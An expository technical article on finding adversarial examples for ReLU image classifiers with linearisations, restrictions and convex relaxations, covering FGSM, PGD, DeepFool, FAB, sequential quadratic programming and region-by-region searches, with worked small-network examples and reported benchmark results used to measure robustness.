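# Generating adversarial examples for image classifiers with convex relaxations

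## The worst-case perturbation problem and ways to make it convex

An adversarial example is an image that is very close to an original image but that a classifier labels differently. Researchers search for such images to measure how robust a classifier is. Most searches follow the gradient of the classifier's scores, the direction in which small pixel changes raise a wrong class's score fastest. Other methods instead solve a convex program, an optimisation problem whose best solution a solver can find reliably, and turn the solution into an image. Most experiments with convex programs date from 2018 to 2022 and used small networks.

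Robustness is easier to state mathematically than accuracy. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that formally defining which pictures show a dog is close to hopeless, but we can define exactly what it means for small changes to a picture not to change its label.

### Images, scores and budgets

An image with d pixel values is a vector x of d numbers, each between 0 and 1. A 28 by 28 grey image has d = 784; a colour image has three values per pixel. A classifier with K classes computes K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) and assigns the class with the highest score. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to every entry. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU.

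Let x⁰ be the original image and y its correct class, and suppose that the classifier gets x⁰ right. The attack objective is the best wrong class's score minus the correct class's score:

g(x) = max over j ≠ y of f_j(x) − f_y(x).

The function g is negative at x⁰, and an attack succeeds at any allowed x where g is above zero. Some papers use the opposite sign. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) uses a margin L = −g, which the attack tries to push below zero. The maximum over classes can be handled by maximising f_j − f_y separately for each wrong class j and keeping the largest result. With ten classes, that makes nine problems per image.

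The attacker must also keep the image looking the same. Balda and colleagues first write this as a condition on an "oracle" classifier, the human eye. Nobody has a formula for the eye, so they replace the condition with a bound on the size of the perturbation x − x⁰. The bound is the perturbation budget ε, and it depends on a norm:

- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
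- the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

A perturbation budget has to be interpreted together with its norm. On a 784-pixel image, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets every pixel change by 0.1 at once, which produces a perturbation with ℓ2 length 2.8 and ℓ1 length 78.4. An ℓ1 budget of 1 allows much less total change, but it is enough to turn one black pixel white. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) calls the norm ball a threat model rather than a theory of perceptual similarity, and values it because it makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible.

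The perturbed image must also be a valid image, so every pixel value has to stay between 0 and 1. This constraint is the pixel box. Together with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it limits pixel i to the interval from max(0, x⁰ᵢ − ε) to min(1, x⁰ᵢ + ε).

The attack problem has two common forms:

- maximise g(x) subject to ‖x − x⁰‖ ≤ ε and the pixel box;
- minimise ‖x − x⁰‖ subject to g(x) > 0 and the pixel box.

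Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, maximise g within an ℓ∞ budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, minimise the distance for all three norms, requiring g to be at least zero rather than above zero so that a closest point exists. An exact answer to one form also answers the other because, leaving aside the borderline case of equality, an adversarial example exists within ε exactly when the minimum distance is below ε. In practice, maximising g requires a new run for each ε, whereas Croce and Hein point out that one run of a minimum-distance attack gives the robust accuracy (the share of test images that stay correctly classified under attack) for every ε.

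In both forms, each image gets its own perturbation, computed from the classifier's behaviour around that image. Finding a universal perturbation, a single pattern meant to fool a classifier on many images, is a different problem.

### A network with two neurons

A network with two inputs and two neurons already shows most of the difficulty, and its exact answer takes a few lines of algebra. Take

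g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − c,

with the original at (0, 0), an ℓ∞ budget of 1 and no pixel box, so that x ranges over the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The positive constant c is the lead of the correct class at the centre, where g = −c.

For any numbers a and b, ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals half of a + b + |a| + |b|. Putting in a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and using the fact that |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, gives

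ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

Neither term on the right can exceed 1 inside the square, so the sum is at most 2. It reaches 2 along the whole right edge, where x₁ = 1. The true maximum of g is therefore 2 − c, and an adversarial example exists exactly when c is below 2. In the minimum-distance form, perturbations of size up to r can raise the sum to at most 2r, so the classifier's decision boundary lies at distance c/2.

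The two diagonals cut the square into quarters, and inside each quarter the network is linear:

| Quarter | Neuron with input x₁ + x₂ | Neuron with input x₁ − x₂ | ReLU sum | Gradient | Largest sum in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | on | on | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Top | on | off | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Bottom | off | on | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Left | off | off | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

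### Why the maximum is hard to find

The table suggests an exact method for any ReLU network, which is going through every combination of on and off, solving the resulting linear problems, and taking the best answer. Two neurons give four problems, and n neurons can give as many as 2ⁿ, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) observe in *Reluplex*. Their test networks, prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, had 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their solver avoids most of the splitting into cases by fixing a neuron's state only when it has to. They also proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP.

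*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows why the problem is hard by reducing maximum cut, a classic NP-hard problem, to maximising a ReLU network's output over a box. Maximum cut asks for a division of a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them. Each node i becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge between i and j becomes two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), whose sum is |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The network adds these sums over all edges. Its output is convex in each input when the others are fixed, so moving an input to 0 or 1, whichever is better, never lowers the output. Doing this for each input in turn puts every node at 0 or 1, where the output equals the number of edges between the two groups. The network's maximum over the box is therefore the size of the maximum cut, so an efficient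 method for maximising every such network would also solve the graph problem efficiently.

Changing the norm does not make the problem easy. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, a 2017 paper, proved hardness for box-shaped perturbation sets. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) showed that verification is hard for networks with only two layers and a single output, for any input set that contains an open set. This covers every ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball with a positive radius.

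Soltanalian proved that even after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ to every weight and bias, no verifier that is always correct can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve all of NP. This result suggests that the hardness does not come only from weights that happen to line up. The theorem covers the worst starting networks and does not establish how hard a typical trained network is to verify.

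The problem is also hard to approximate. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation of the minimum ℓ1 distance within a factor of roughly ln n for a network of n neurons.

### Convex programs and three substitutes

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A function is concave if its graph never falls below the line segment joining any two points on it, and convex if its graph never rises above that segment. A convex program maximises a concave function, or minimises a convex one, over a convex set.

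In a convex program, every local optimum is a global optimum. Suppose the feasible set contains a better point than the current one. The segment between them lies inside the set, and every step along it improves the objective, so there are better points arbitrarily close to the current point, and it is not a local optimum. A solver that can find no better point nearby has therefore found a global optimum. Linear programs have a linear objective and linear constraints. Quadratic programs also allow squares and products of variables, and can be non-convex. Semidefinite programs have a matrix as their variable and require that it have no negative eigenvalues.

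The perturbation budget and the pixel box are already convex sets, so the obstacle to convexity is g. In the two-neuron network, the ReLU sum equals 1 at (0, 1) and (0, −1) but 0 at their midpoint, where a concave function would have to be at least 1.

Linearisation keeps the budget and replaces g with its first-order approximation at some point z:

g(x) ≈ g(z) + ∇g(z) · (x − z).

Balda and colleagues build their attacks this way, and for the usual norms the resulting program has a closed-form solution. However, its predicted value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true maximum. If the gradient at the centre of the two-neuron example is taken to be zero, the linear model predicts −c over the entire square and underestimates the true maximum by 2. The linear model can also overestimate. For example, linearising −ReLU(t) at t = ½ gives −t, which predicts 1 at t = −1, where the real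 value is 0. The program's output is still a real image, and one pass through the network gives its real score.

A restriction keeps g unchanged and shrinks the set of inputs to search. One restriction requires every neuron to keep the on or off state it has at a chosen point. Each state is then a linear inequality on x, and the network is exactly linear on the region these inequalities define, so the search there is a linear program. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) searched the linear region around the original image and applied the method to a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Every solution of a restriction is a real input with its real score, so the restricted optimum can't exceed the true maximum, but it can fall well short. In the two-neuron network, the right quarter yields 2 and the left quarter yields 0, so searching only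 the left quarter would miss every adversarial example.

Relaxation enlarges the feasible set until it is convex. This is usually done by giving each neuron's output its own variable v and replacing the equation v = ReLU(t) with inequalities that hold for every true pair (t, v) but also admit some false ones. Zhao stresses that the enlarged set may contain activations that no input produces, but must never leave out a true one. Since the solver can still choose any real computation, the optimum is an upper bound on g. However, the optimal solution may not correspond to a real computation. If the actual network gives the solution's input a lower score than the relaxation's optimum, the solution is spurious. Rounding turns a relaxation's solution into an actual input, and a relaxation is tight when its optimum equals the true maximum.

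Papers use these words inconsistently. Balda and colleagues, for instance, call their linearisations of g "relaxations", although their program gives no upper bound. Someone judging an evaluation should check which set the program optimises over and whether g is exact on that set.

### Bounds and verdicts

Any real input within the budget gives a lower bound on the maximum of g, whichever method found it, and any relaxation gives an upper bound. So

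attack value ≤ true maximum ≤ relaxation value.

If the attack value is above zero, the image is attacked, since the attack has found an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the classifier. If the relaxation value is zero or below, the image is certified, since no input within the budget can have g above zero. If the attack value is zero or below and the relaxation value is above zero, the verdict is unknown.

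The two-neuron network can produce all three verdicts. The true maximum of its ReLU sum is 2, but a linear programming relaxation gives 3. With c = 1, the input (1, 0) has g = 1, so the image is attacked. With c = 3.5, the relaxation value is −0.5, so the image is certified. With c = 2.5, the best possible attack reaches −0.5 but the relaxation value is 0.5, so the verdict is unknown even though no adversarial example exists. The verdict can also be unknown when an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it.

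According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier eventually decides every image, but its search can grow exponentially in the worst case. An incomplete verifier solves a polynomial-time relaxation and leaves some images undecided. Awasthi and colleagues instead allow the algorithm to exceed the perturbation budget ε, returning a point as far as γε from the image, provided that g at that point is at least its true maximum within ε. If g is above zero there, the point is an adversarial example for the larger budget γε; if not, no adversarial example exists within ε. The algorithm gives an answer for every image, but when the example it finds is farther away than ε, there may or may not be another within ε.

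The share of images in a test set that are robust lies between the certified share and the share on which every attack failed. If attacks break 40 of 100 correctly classified images and a relaxation certifies 35, then between 35 and 60 of the images are robust. Running only attacks gives the upper end of this range. Croce and Hein found that attacks in use in 2020 sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum distance, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

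### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step. It computes the gradient at the original image and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

x = x⁰ + ε · sign(∇g(x⁰)).

The original version uses the gradient of the training loss in place of g. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the 2014 experiments, a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that the method's designers aimed for speed and did not try to find the smallest perturbation.

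Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps. Despite the name, an attack that maximises g climbs. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each pixel back to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1.
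5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and keep the input with the highest g.

Evaluators usually run the procedure from several random starting points because, as Zhao warns, one failed attack is no evidence of robustness. PGD is the standard baseline for other attacks. A common stronger baseline is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of mostly gradient-based attacks. The choice of objective also affects how well an attack works. PGD often tries to maximize the cross-entropy loss used in training, but Croce and Hein show that multiplying all the scores by a large constant shrinks this loss's gradient towards zero on correctly classified images, without changing any predicted label.

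*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) analyses a continuous-time version of PGD and finds that it halts wherever the gradient is zero, whether or not the point is a maximum. In the two-neuron network, PGD gets stuck this way at the centre, the most natural starting point. Both neurons have input exactly 0 there, where ReLU has a kink and no derivative. Common deep learning libraries set that derivative to 0, so the computed gradient is (0, 0), FGSM returns the original image, and PGD never moves, even though moving right would raise the ReLU sum at a rate of 2. PGD also cannot move from points in the left quarter, where x₁ is below −|x₂|, because both neurons are off and the actual gradient is zero.

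PGD succeeds from starting points in the other three quarters. From the right quarter, it moves straight to the right edge. From the top quarter, it moves diagonally until x₂ reaches 1 and then along the top edge to (1, 1). The path from the bottom quarter mirrors this one and ends at (1, −1). The ReLU sum is 2 at all of these end points. A uniformly random start therefore fails one time in four, and five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand.

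PGD needs few restarts here only because the network is so small. If we put 20 copies of the network side by side, each with its own two inputs, add up their outputs, and set c just below the new maximum of 40, PGD succeeds only if no copy starts in its flat quarter. This happens with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so PGD needs more than 300 random starts on average.

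## Solving a convex program on a local linear model of the classifier

Near an image, a classifier's scores change almost linearly with the pixels, and a single formula gives the maximum of a linear function within a norm budget. Some attacks therefore replace the scores with a linear approximation, which takes little computation but becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Others restrict the search to one linear region of a ReLU network at a time.

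### The first-order program

With a norm bound on the perturbation η and a linearisation in place of g, the attack problem of Balda and colleagues becomes:

find η with g(x⁰) + ∇g(x⁰) · η > 0 and ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

The chain rule gives the gradients of all the scores as the rows of the product D_L W_L ⋯ D₁ W₁, where W_l is the weight matrix of layer l and D_l is the diagonal matrix of its activation derivatives. In a ReLU network, D_l has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off.

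The program may have no solution. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation within the budget can raise the linear model by at most ε‖∇g(x⁰)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual norm of the p-norm. An ℓ∞ budget pairs with the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, an ℓ1 budget pairs with its ℓ∞ norm, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. The program is therefore infeasible if ε‖∇g(x⁰)‖_q is less than −g(x⁰), the lead of the correct class. The linear model first reaches zero at the budget

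ε_lin = −g(x⁰) / ‖∇g(x⁰)‖_q.

Balda and colleagues avoid infeasibility by keeping one of the two conditions and optimising the other. If they keep the budget and maximise the linear model, pixel i changes by

ηᵢ = ε · sign(∂ᵢg) · |∂ᵢg|^(q−1) / ‖∇g‖_q^(q−1).

For an ℓ∞ budget, q = 1 and the exponents become zero, so the perturbation is the FGSM step. For an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation points along the gradient. An ℓ1 budget is a limiting case in which the whole budget can go to the pixel with the largest gradient entry.

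If they instead require the linear model to reach zero and minimise the norm, the perturbation has the same direction and length ε_lin:

ηᵢ = −g(x⁰) · sign(∂ᵢg) · |∂ᵢg|^(q−1) / ‖∇g‖_q^q.

This is one step of DeepFool, an attack from 2015. The exponent in the denominator should be q. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), the longer version of the work, prints q − 1, which gives a step of the wrong length.

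Take an image with three pixels, g(x⁰) = −0.6 and gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.1), and leave the pixel box aside for now:

| Budget norm | Dual norm of the gradient | ε_lin | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.9 | 0.667 | (0.667, −0.667, 0.667) |
| ℓ2 | 0.592 | 1.014 | (0.857, −0.514, 0.171) |
| ℓ1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | (1.2, 0, 0) |

Each perturbation raises the linear model's output by exactly 0.6. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the output can rise by at most 0.45, so the first program is infeasible and the maximisation returns a predicted g of −0.15.

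These budgets are large because the image has only three pixels. In a 784-pixel image, gradient entries with an average size of 0.01 give an ℓ1 norm of 7.84, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.077 is enough to close the same gap of 0.6.

### Why ε_lin is not a certificate

Balda and colleagues describe ε_lin as the smallest norm an adversarial perturbation should have, and propose averaging it over a test set to measure robustness. However, the lower bound applies only to the linear model, and a much smaller perturbation can change the real network's prediction.

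Suppose the real classifier in the example has one more neuron, so that

g = −0.6 + 0.5η₁ − 0.3η₂ + 0.1η₃ + ReLU(2η₁ − 0.4).

The neuron is off at the original image, so it changes neither g nor the gradient there, and ε_lin is still 0.667 for the ℓ∞ norm. But once η₁ passes 0.2, the neuron turns on and g rises much faster. The closest adversarial example is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/2.9, or about 0.345. An evaluator who treated ε_lin as a certificate would wrongly declare the image robust at a budget of 0.5.

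The error can also go the other way. If the network subtracts the neuron's output instead of adding it, raising η₁ beyond 0.2 lowers g, and the true distance is 1.25. So with the same value and gradient at the original image, the true distance can be about half or about twice the estimate.

A valid lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example requires bounding the gradient over the whole budget. If the gradient's dual norm is at most G at every point within ε of the image, then g can't rise by more than εG. In the first version of the example, the largest gradient is (2.5, −0.3, 0.1), so G = 2.9 and no adversarial example is closer than 0.6/2.9, or 0.207. This bound is valid but well below the true distance of 0.345. For a deep network, finding a useful G is itself hard.

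### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Balda and colleagues tested their attack on four networks, limiting the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a fully connected network with hidden layers of 150 and 100 neurons and the small convolutional network LeNet-5. For CIFAR-10, they used Network in Network (NIN) and a 40-layer DenseNet. They measured the fooling ratio, the percentage of correctly classified images that the classifier mislabels after the perturbation.

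Their single-step attack on g had a higher fooling ratio than FGSM. A version that takes less computation, which lowers the correct class's score and ignores the other classes, performed about as well as FGSM. Their iterative version divides the budget ε into T steps of size ε/T and recomputes the gradient before each one. According to the longer paper, it outperformed both DeepFool and PGD. On one of the MNIST networks and one of the CIFAR-10 networks, though, the iterative attacks sometimes improved little on the single-step ones.

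These gains are hard to attribute to convex programming. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the iterative attack is sign-gradient ascent on g, much like PGD. The PGD baseline used the cross-entropy loss, so the two attacks differed in their objective as well as their steps. The convex formulation is more useful when the attacker has further convex constraints, since a solver can handle these even when no closed-form solution exists.

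They also compared three measures of robustness:

| Network | Test error | Mean relative size of DeepFool's perturbation | Mean ε_lin | Budget at which DeepFool fools over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.7% | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 0.9% | 0.077 | 0.061 | 0.164 |
| NIN (CIFAR-10) | 13.8% | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet (CIFAR-10) | 5.2% | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

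The last column gives DeepFool's budgets, which do not measure the strength of Balda and colleagues' own attack. The budgets range from about 2.6 levels for DenseNet to about 42 for LeNet-5 on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

All three measures rank the networks in the same order, so ε_lin may be good enough for a rough comparison, but it is much less reliable as an absolute distance. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, its mean is a third of DeepFool's figure and about a fifth of the budget that fools nearly every image. The comparison with DeepFool is only approximate, because DeepFool's figure divides each perturbation by the image's largest pixel value. It is also unclear from the table whether the linear model underestimates the distance or DeepFool's perturbations are longer than necessary.

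### DeepFool

The obvious remedy for an inaccurate linear model is to move to its solution, linearise again there, and repeat. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, do this as follows:

1. At the current point, compute for every wrong class j the gap f_y − f_j and the gradient of f_j − f_y.
2. Divide each gap by the dual norm of its gradient, which gives the distance to that class's linearised boundary.
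3. Move to the nearest of these boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed; otherwise return to step 1.

The iterates often converge to a point on the decision boundary, so the attack ends by multiplying the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

The class with the second-highest score does not always have the nearest boundary. In the three-pixel example, the runner-up is 0.6 behind and its gradient has ℓ2 length 0.592, so its boundary is 1.014 away. If another class were 0.9 behind but its gradient had length 1.5, its boundary would be only 0.6 away. DeepFool would move towards this class, while a linearisation of g at the original image would account for only the runner-up.

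With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding a zero of g. It is also close to sequential convex programming, which solves a non-convex problem by repeatedly linearising its constraints. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the next boundary, but several short steps in different directions can end farther from the original image than necessary.

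In the DeepFool paper's tests, the method usually needed fewer than three iterations. On GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, the average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's size in the ℓ2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. The comparison disadvantaged FGSM, which had to use a single perturbation size large enough to fool 90% of all images, while DeepFool adapted its perturbation to each image. FGSM is also designed for the ℓ∞ norm. DeepFool's advantage shrank to a factor of about two to three when perturbations were measured in that norm on four smaller networks.

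They also showed how a weak attack can mislead an evaluator. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and tracked its robustness with both attacks. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and did not detect a loss of robustness after the first extra pass over the data.

### FAB

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, linearises the classifier's decision boundaries as DeepFool does but computes its steps differently. Most importantly, it accounts for the allowed range of pixel values when computing each step and biases the step toward the original image.

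DeepFool projects onto a hyperplane as if pixels could take any value, then clips them to the range from 0 to 1, which can undo part of the step. If the three-pixel image has values (0.2, 0.9, 0.3), the ℓ2 step from the table raises the first pixel to 1.057. Clipping it to 1 leaves the linear model at −0.029, just short of the boundary. FAB solves a convex program for the closest point on the hyperplane that is also inside the box of valid pixel values. In this example, the first pixel rises by 0.8, which contributes 0.4, and the other two change by −0.6 and 0.2, which together contribute the remaining 0.2. The result is (1, 0.3, 0.5), at an ℓ2 distance of 1.020, only slightly farther than the unconstrained solution. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, solving this program takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If the hyperplane misses the box, FAB moves to the corner of the box closest to the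 hyperplane.

To stay close to the original image, FAB makes two projections onto the same hyperplane, one from the current point and one from the original x⁰. Writing P for the projection, the next point is

x_new = (1 − α) · P(x) + α · P(x⁰).

The weight α is the current point's distance to the hyperplane divided by the sum of both distances, capped at 0.1 in most experiments. If the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and the attack relies mostly on the linear model made there. The attack also overshoots the hyperplane slightly, by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

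When FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, following the decision boundary to closer points. It then shortens the best perturbation with a brief search along the line to the original. Random restarts let the attack approach the boundary from other sides.

Croce and Hein evaluated FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets per norm. These are the average robust accuracies in percent, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

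| Norm | FAB, 100 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 45.47 | 46.07 | 58.81 |
| ℓ2 | 35.57 | 44.94 | 56.10 |

For ℓ1, FAB reached 29.46 and PGD 49.51. FAB's advantage depended on the norm and the dataset. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and FAB was stronger for ℓ1.

The scale of the scores also doesn't affect FAB, since multiplying them all by a constant doesn't move any linearised boundary. This mattered in a test of a CIFAR-10 defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where PGD on the cross-entropy loss left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, the same attack with a better step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the unmodified network.

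FAB needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because it needs a gradient for each class to find the nearest boundary. For datasets such as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein use a targeted version that linearises only the boundary with one chosen class per restart. This version became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

### Sequential quadratic programming

DeepFool and FAB project onto one class boundary at a time. Sequential quadratic programming handles the boundaries with all classes together, and can also account for their curvature. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming*, fix a target class j and minimise half the squared ℓ2 distance to the original image, subject to class j having the highest score. At the current point x, their attack (SQUAT) looks for a step d that solves a quadratic program:

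minimise (x − x⁰) · d + ½ dᵀHd, subject to the linearised class constraints.

In the early iterations, H is the identity matrix, so the objective equals the true squared distance up to a constant factor and term. The program therefore finds the point closest to the original at which the linear model favours class j. Later iterations replace H with the second derivatives of the Lagrangian, which is the objective plus a weighted sum of the constraints, to include the curvature of the decision boundary.

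A ReLU network's raw scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Later iterations can add new information only if the constraints use a smooth function of the scores, such as softmax probabilities, or if the network has smooth activations.

The method converges only from a good starting point, so SQUAT begins at a random image of the target class instead of the original. It then runs about 2,000 first-order iterations and, on average, some 20 second-order ones. Beuzeville and colleagues tested it on one small convolutional network for MNIST, trained in three ways, and reported the median ℓ2 distance over 500 images:

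| Attack | Standard training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 2.61 | 1.63 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.28 | 2.59 | 2.41 |

ALMA, an attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs, beat SQUAT on both adversarially trained networks and used much less computation. On the ℓ∞-trained network, it needed about 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes per image, while SQUAT needed about 18,000 and 36,000.

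SQUAT is also sensitive to its first-order step size. In short trial runs on the ℓ∞-trained network, the median distance was 1.68 with a step size of 0.4 and 2.01 with 0.5. The step size was chosen for each network by comparing such runs, so SQUAT's lead of 0.02 under standard training is weak evidence of how it would do on a new network.

### Exact programs on one linear region

Linearising a ReLU network at a point y gives the same linear function as restricting the network to y's linear region. The restriction also adds inequalities that keep the solution inside that region, where the linear function matches the network.

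Croce and Hein (2018) write out these inequalities in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. A forward pass at y shows which neurons are on. With these states fixed, the input to each neuron is a linear function of the image z plus a constant, v · z + a. The inequality is v · z + a ≥ 0 for a neuron that is on at y and v · z + a ≤ 0 for one that is off. In a network with N hidden neurons, the N inequalities together define a convex region with flat sides.

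For each wrong class j, the closest adversarial example in the region solves

minimise ‖z − x⁰‖_p subject to f_j(z) ≥ f_y(z), the N region inequalities and the pixel box.

All the constraints are linear. For the ℓ2 norm, minimising the squared distance gives a convex quadratic program. The ℓ∞ version is a linear program that minimises one extra variable t, with the added constraints −t ≤ zᵢ − x⁰ᵢ ≤ t for every pixel. The ℓ1 version is also a linear program, with one extra variable per pixel. A solver can start with a few of the inequalities and add those that its solution violates.

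The earlier three-pixel example shows the risk of searching only the original image's region, as *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* did. The extra neuron is off at the original, so staying in that region requires η₁ ≤ 0.2. The other two pixels must then supply the rest of the change, and the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has an ℓ∞ norm of 1.25. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the program with the pixel box has no solution, even though the neighboring region contains an adversarial example at a distance of 0.345.

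### The two-neuron network, region by region

For the two-neuron network in the previous section, four small programs cover every region. Take c = 1, so that g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1, with the original image at (0, 0):

| Quarter | g in this quarter | Largest g for an ℓ∞ budget of 1 | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, at (0.5, 0) |
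| Top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707, at (0.5, 0.5) |
| Bottom | x₁ − x₂ − 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707, at (0.5, −0.5) |
| Left | −1 | −1 | none | none |

A search confined to the left quarter fails completely, because g is constant there and the minimum-distance program has no solution.

A search that starts in the top quarter does find an adversarial example, (0.5, 0.5), but in the ℓ2 norm it is 41% farther away than the closest one, (0.5, 0). The solution lies on the diagonal between the top and right quarters, so half of the points in a small disc around it belong to the right quarter. Sampling a nearby point and solving the program in that point's region therefore soon gives (0.5, 0).

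The original image lies on the border of all four quarters, so a coding convention determines where the search begins. If the program treats a neuron with input exactly 0 as on, it starts in the right-hand quarter and finds the optimum immediately. If it treats the neuron as off, it starts in the left-hand quarter and finds nothing. Such ties are very rare in trained networks, but searches end up in poor regions more often.

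### Moving from region to region

A deep network has far too many regions to check them all. It might seem natural to solve the program in one region and then cross into the neighbour that its solution touches. Croce and Hein found that this doesn't work in practice, because the solution usually lies where many of the region's sides meet. Many regions touch such a point, and their number grows roughly exponentially with the number of sides that meet there. They therefore choose regions at random:

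1. Start with an adversarial example from DeepFool, shortened by a search along the line to the original image.
2. Solve the quadratic program in the original image's own region.
3. Sample random points around several of the best examples so far, and solve the program in each point's region.
4. Sample more points around the single best example, and solve the program in their regions too.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 within a smaller radius.

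The search keeps several examples, which can be up to 1.5 times as far from the original as the best one, so that it doesn't settle too early in one area. With the paper's settings, the attack samples at most 1,531 points per image. Large regions are more likely to contain a sampled point, so the search covers more of the input space than if it chose regions with equal probability.

Croce and Hein could compare the attack with an exact solver on two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden neurons. The attack found the closest adversarial example for all 50 test images. It took up to about two seconds per image, while their implementation of the exact method took over 1,000 seconds.

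The baseline for larger networks was the Carlini–Wagner attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which replaces the constraint on the label with a penalty. It runs gradient descent on the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a misclassification loss, and searches for a constant that works well. In 2018 it was the standard attack for finding small ℓ2 perturbations.

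Croce and Hein trained fully connected networks with one, five and ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They used adversarial training for half of the 18 networks. On 16 of the 18, Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those of the region attack.

The paper claims an improvement in 17 of the 18 experiments. One of the 17 is the ten-layer MNIST network with adversarial training, where Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 0.3% shorter on average. That average leaves out 61 of the 500 images, for which Carlini–Wagner found no adversarial example. The region attack found one for every image, so counting this network in its favour is reasonable. The exception is the ten-layer MNIST network with standard training, where Carlini–Wagner was 1.1% better and had no failures.

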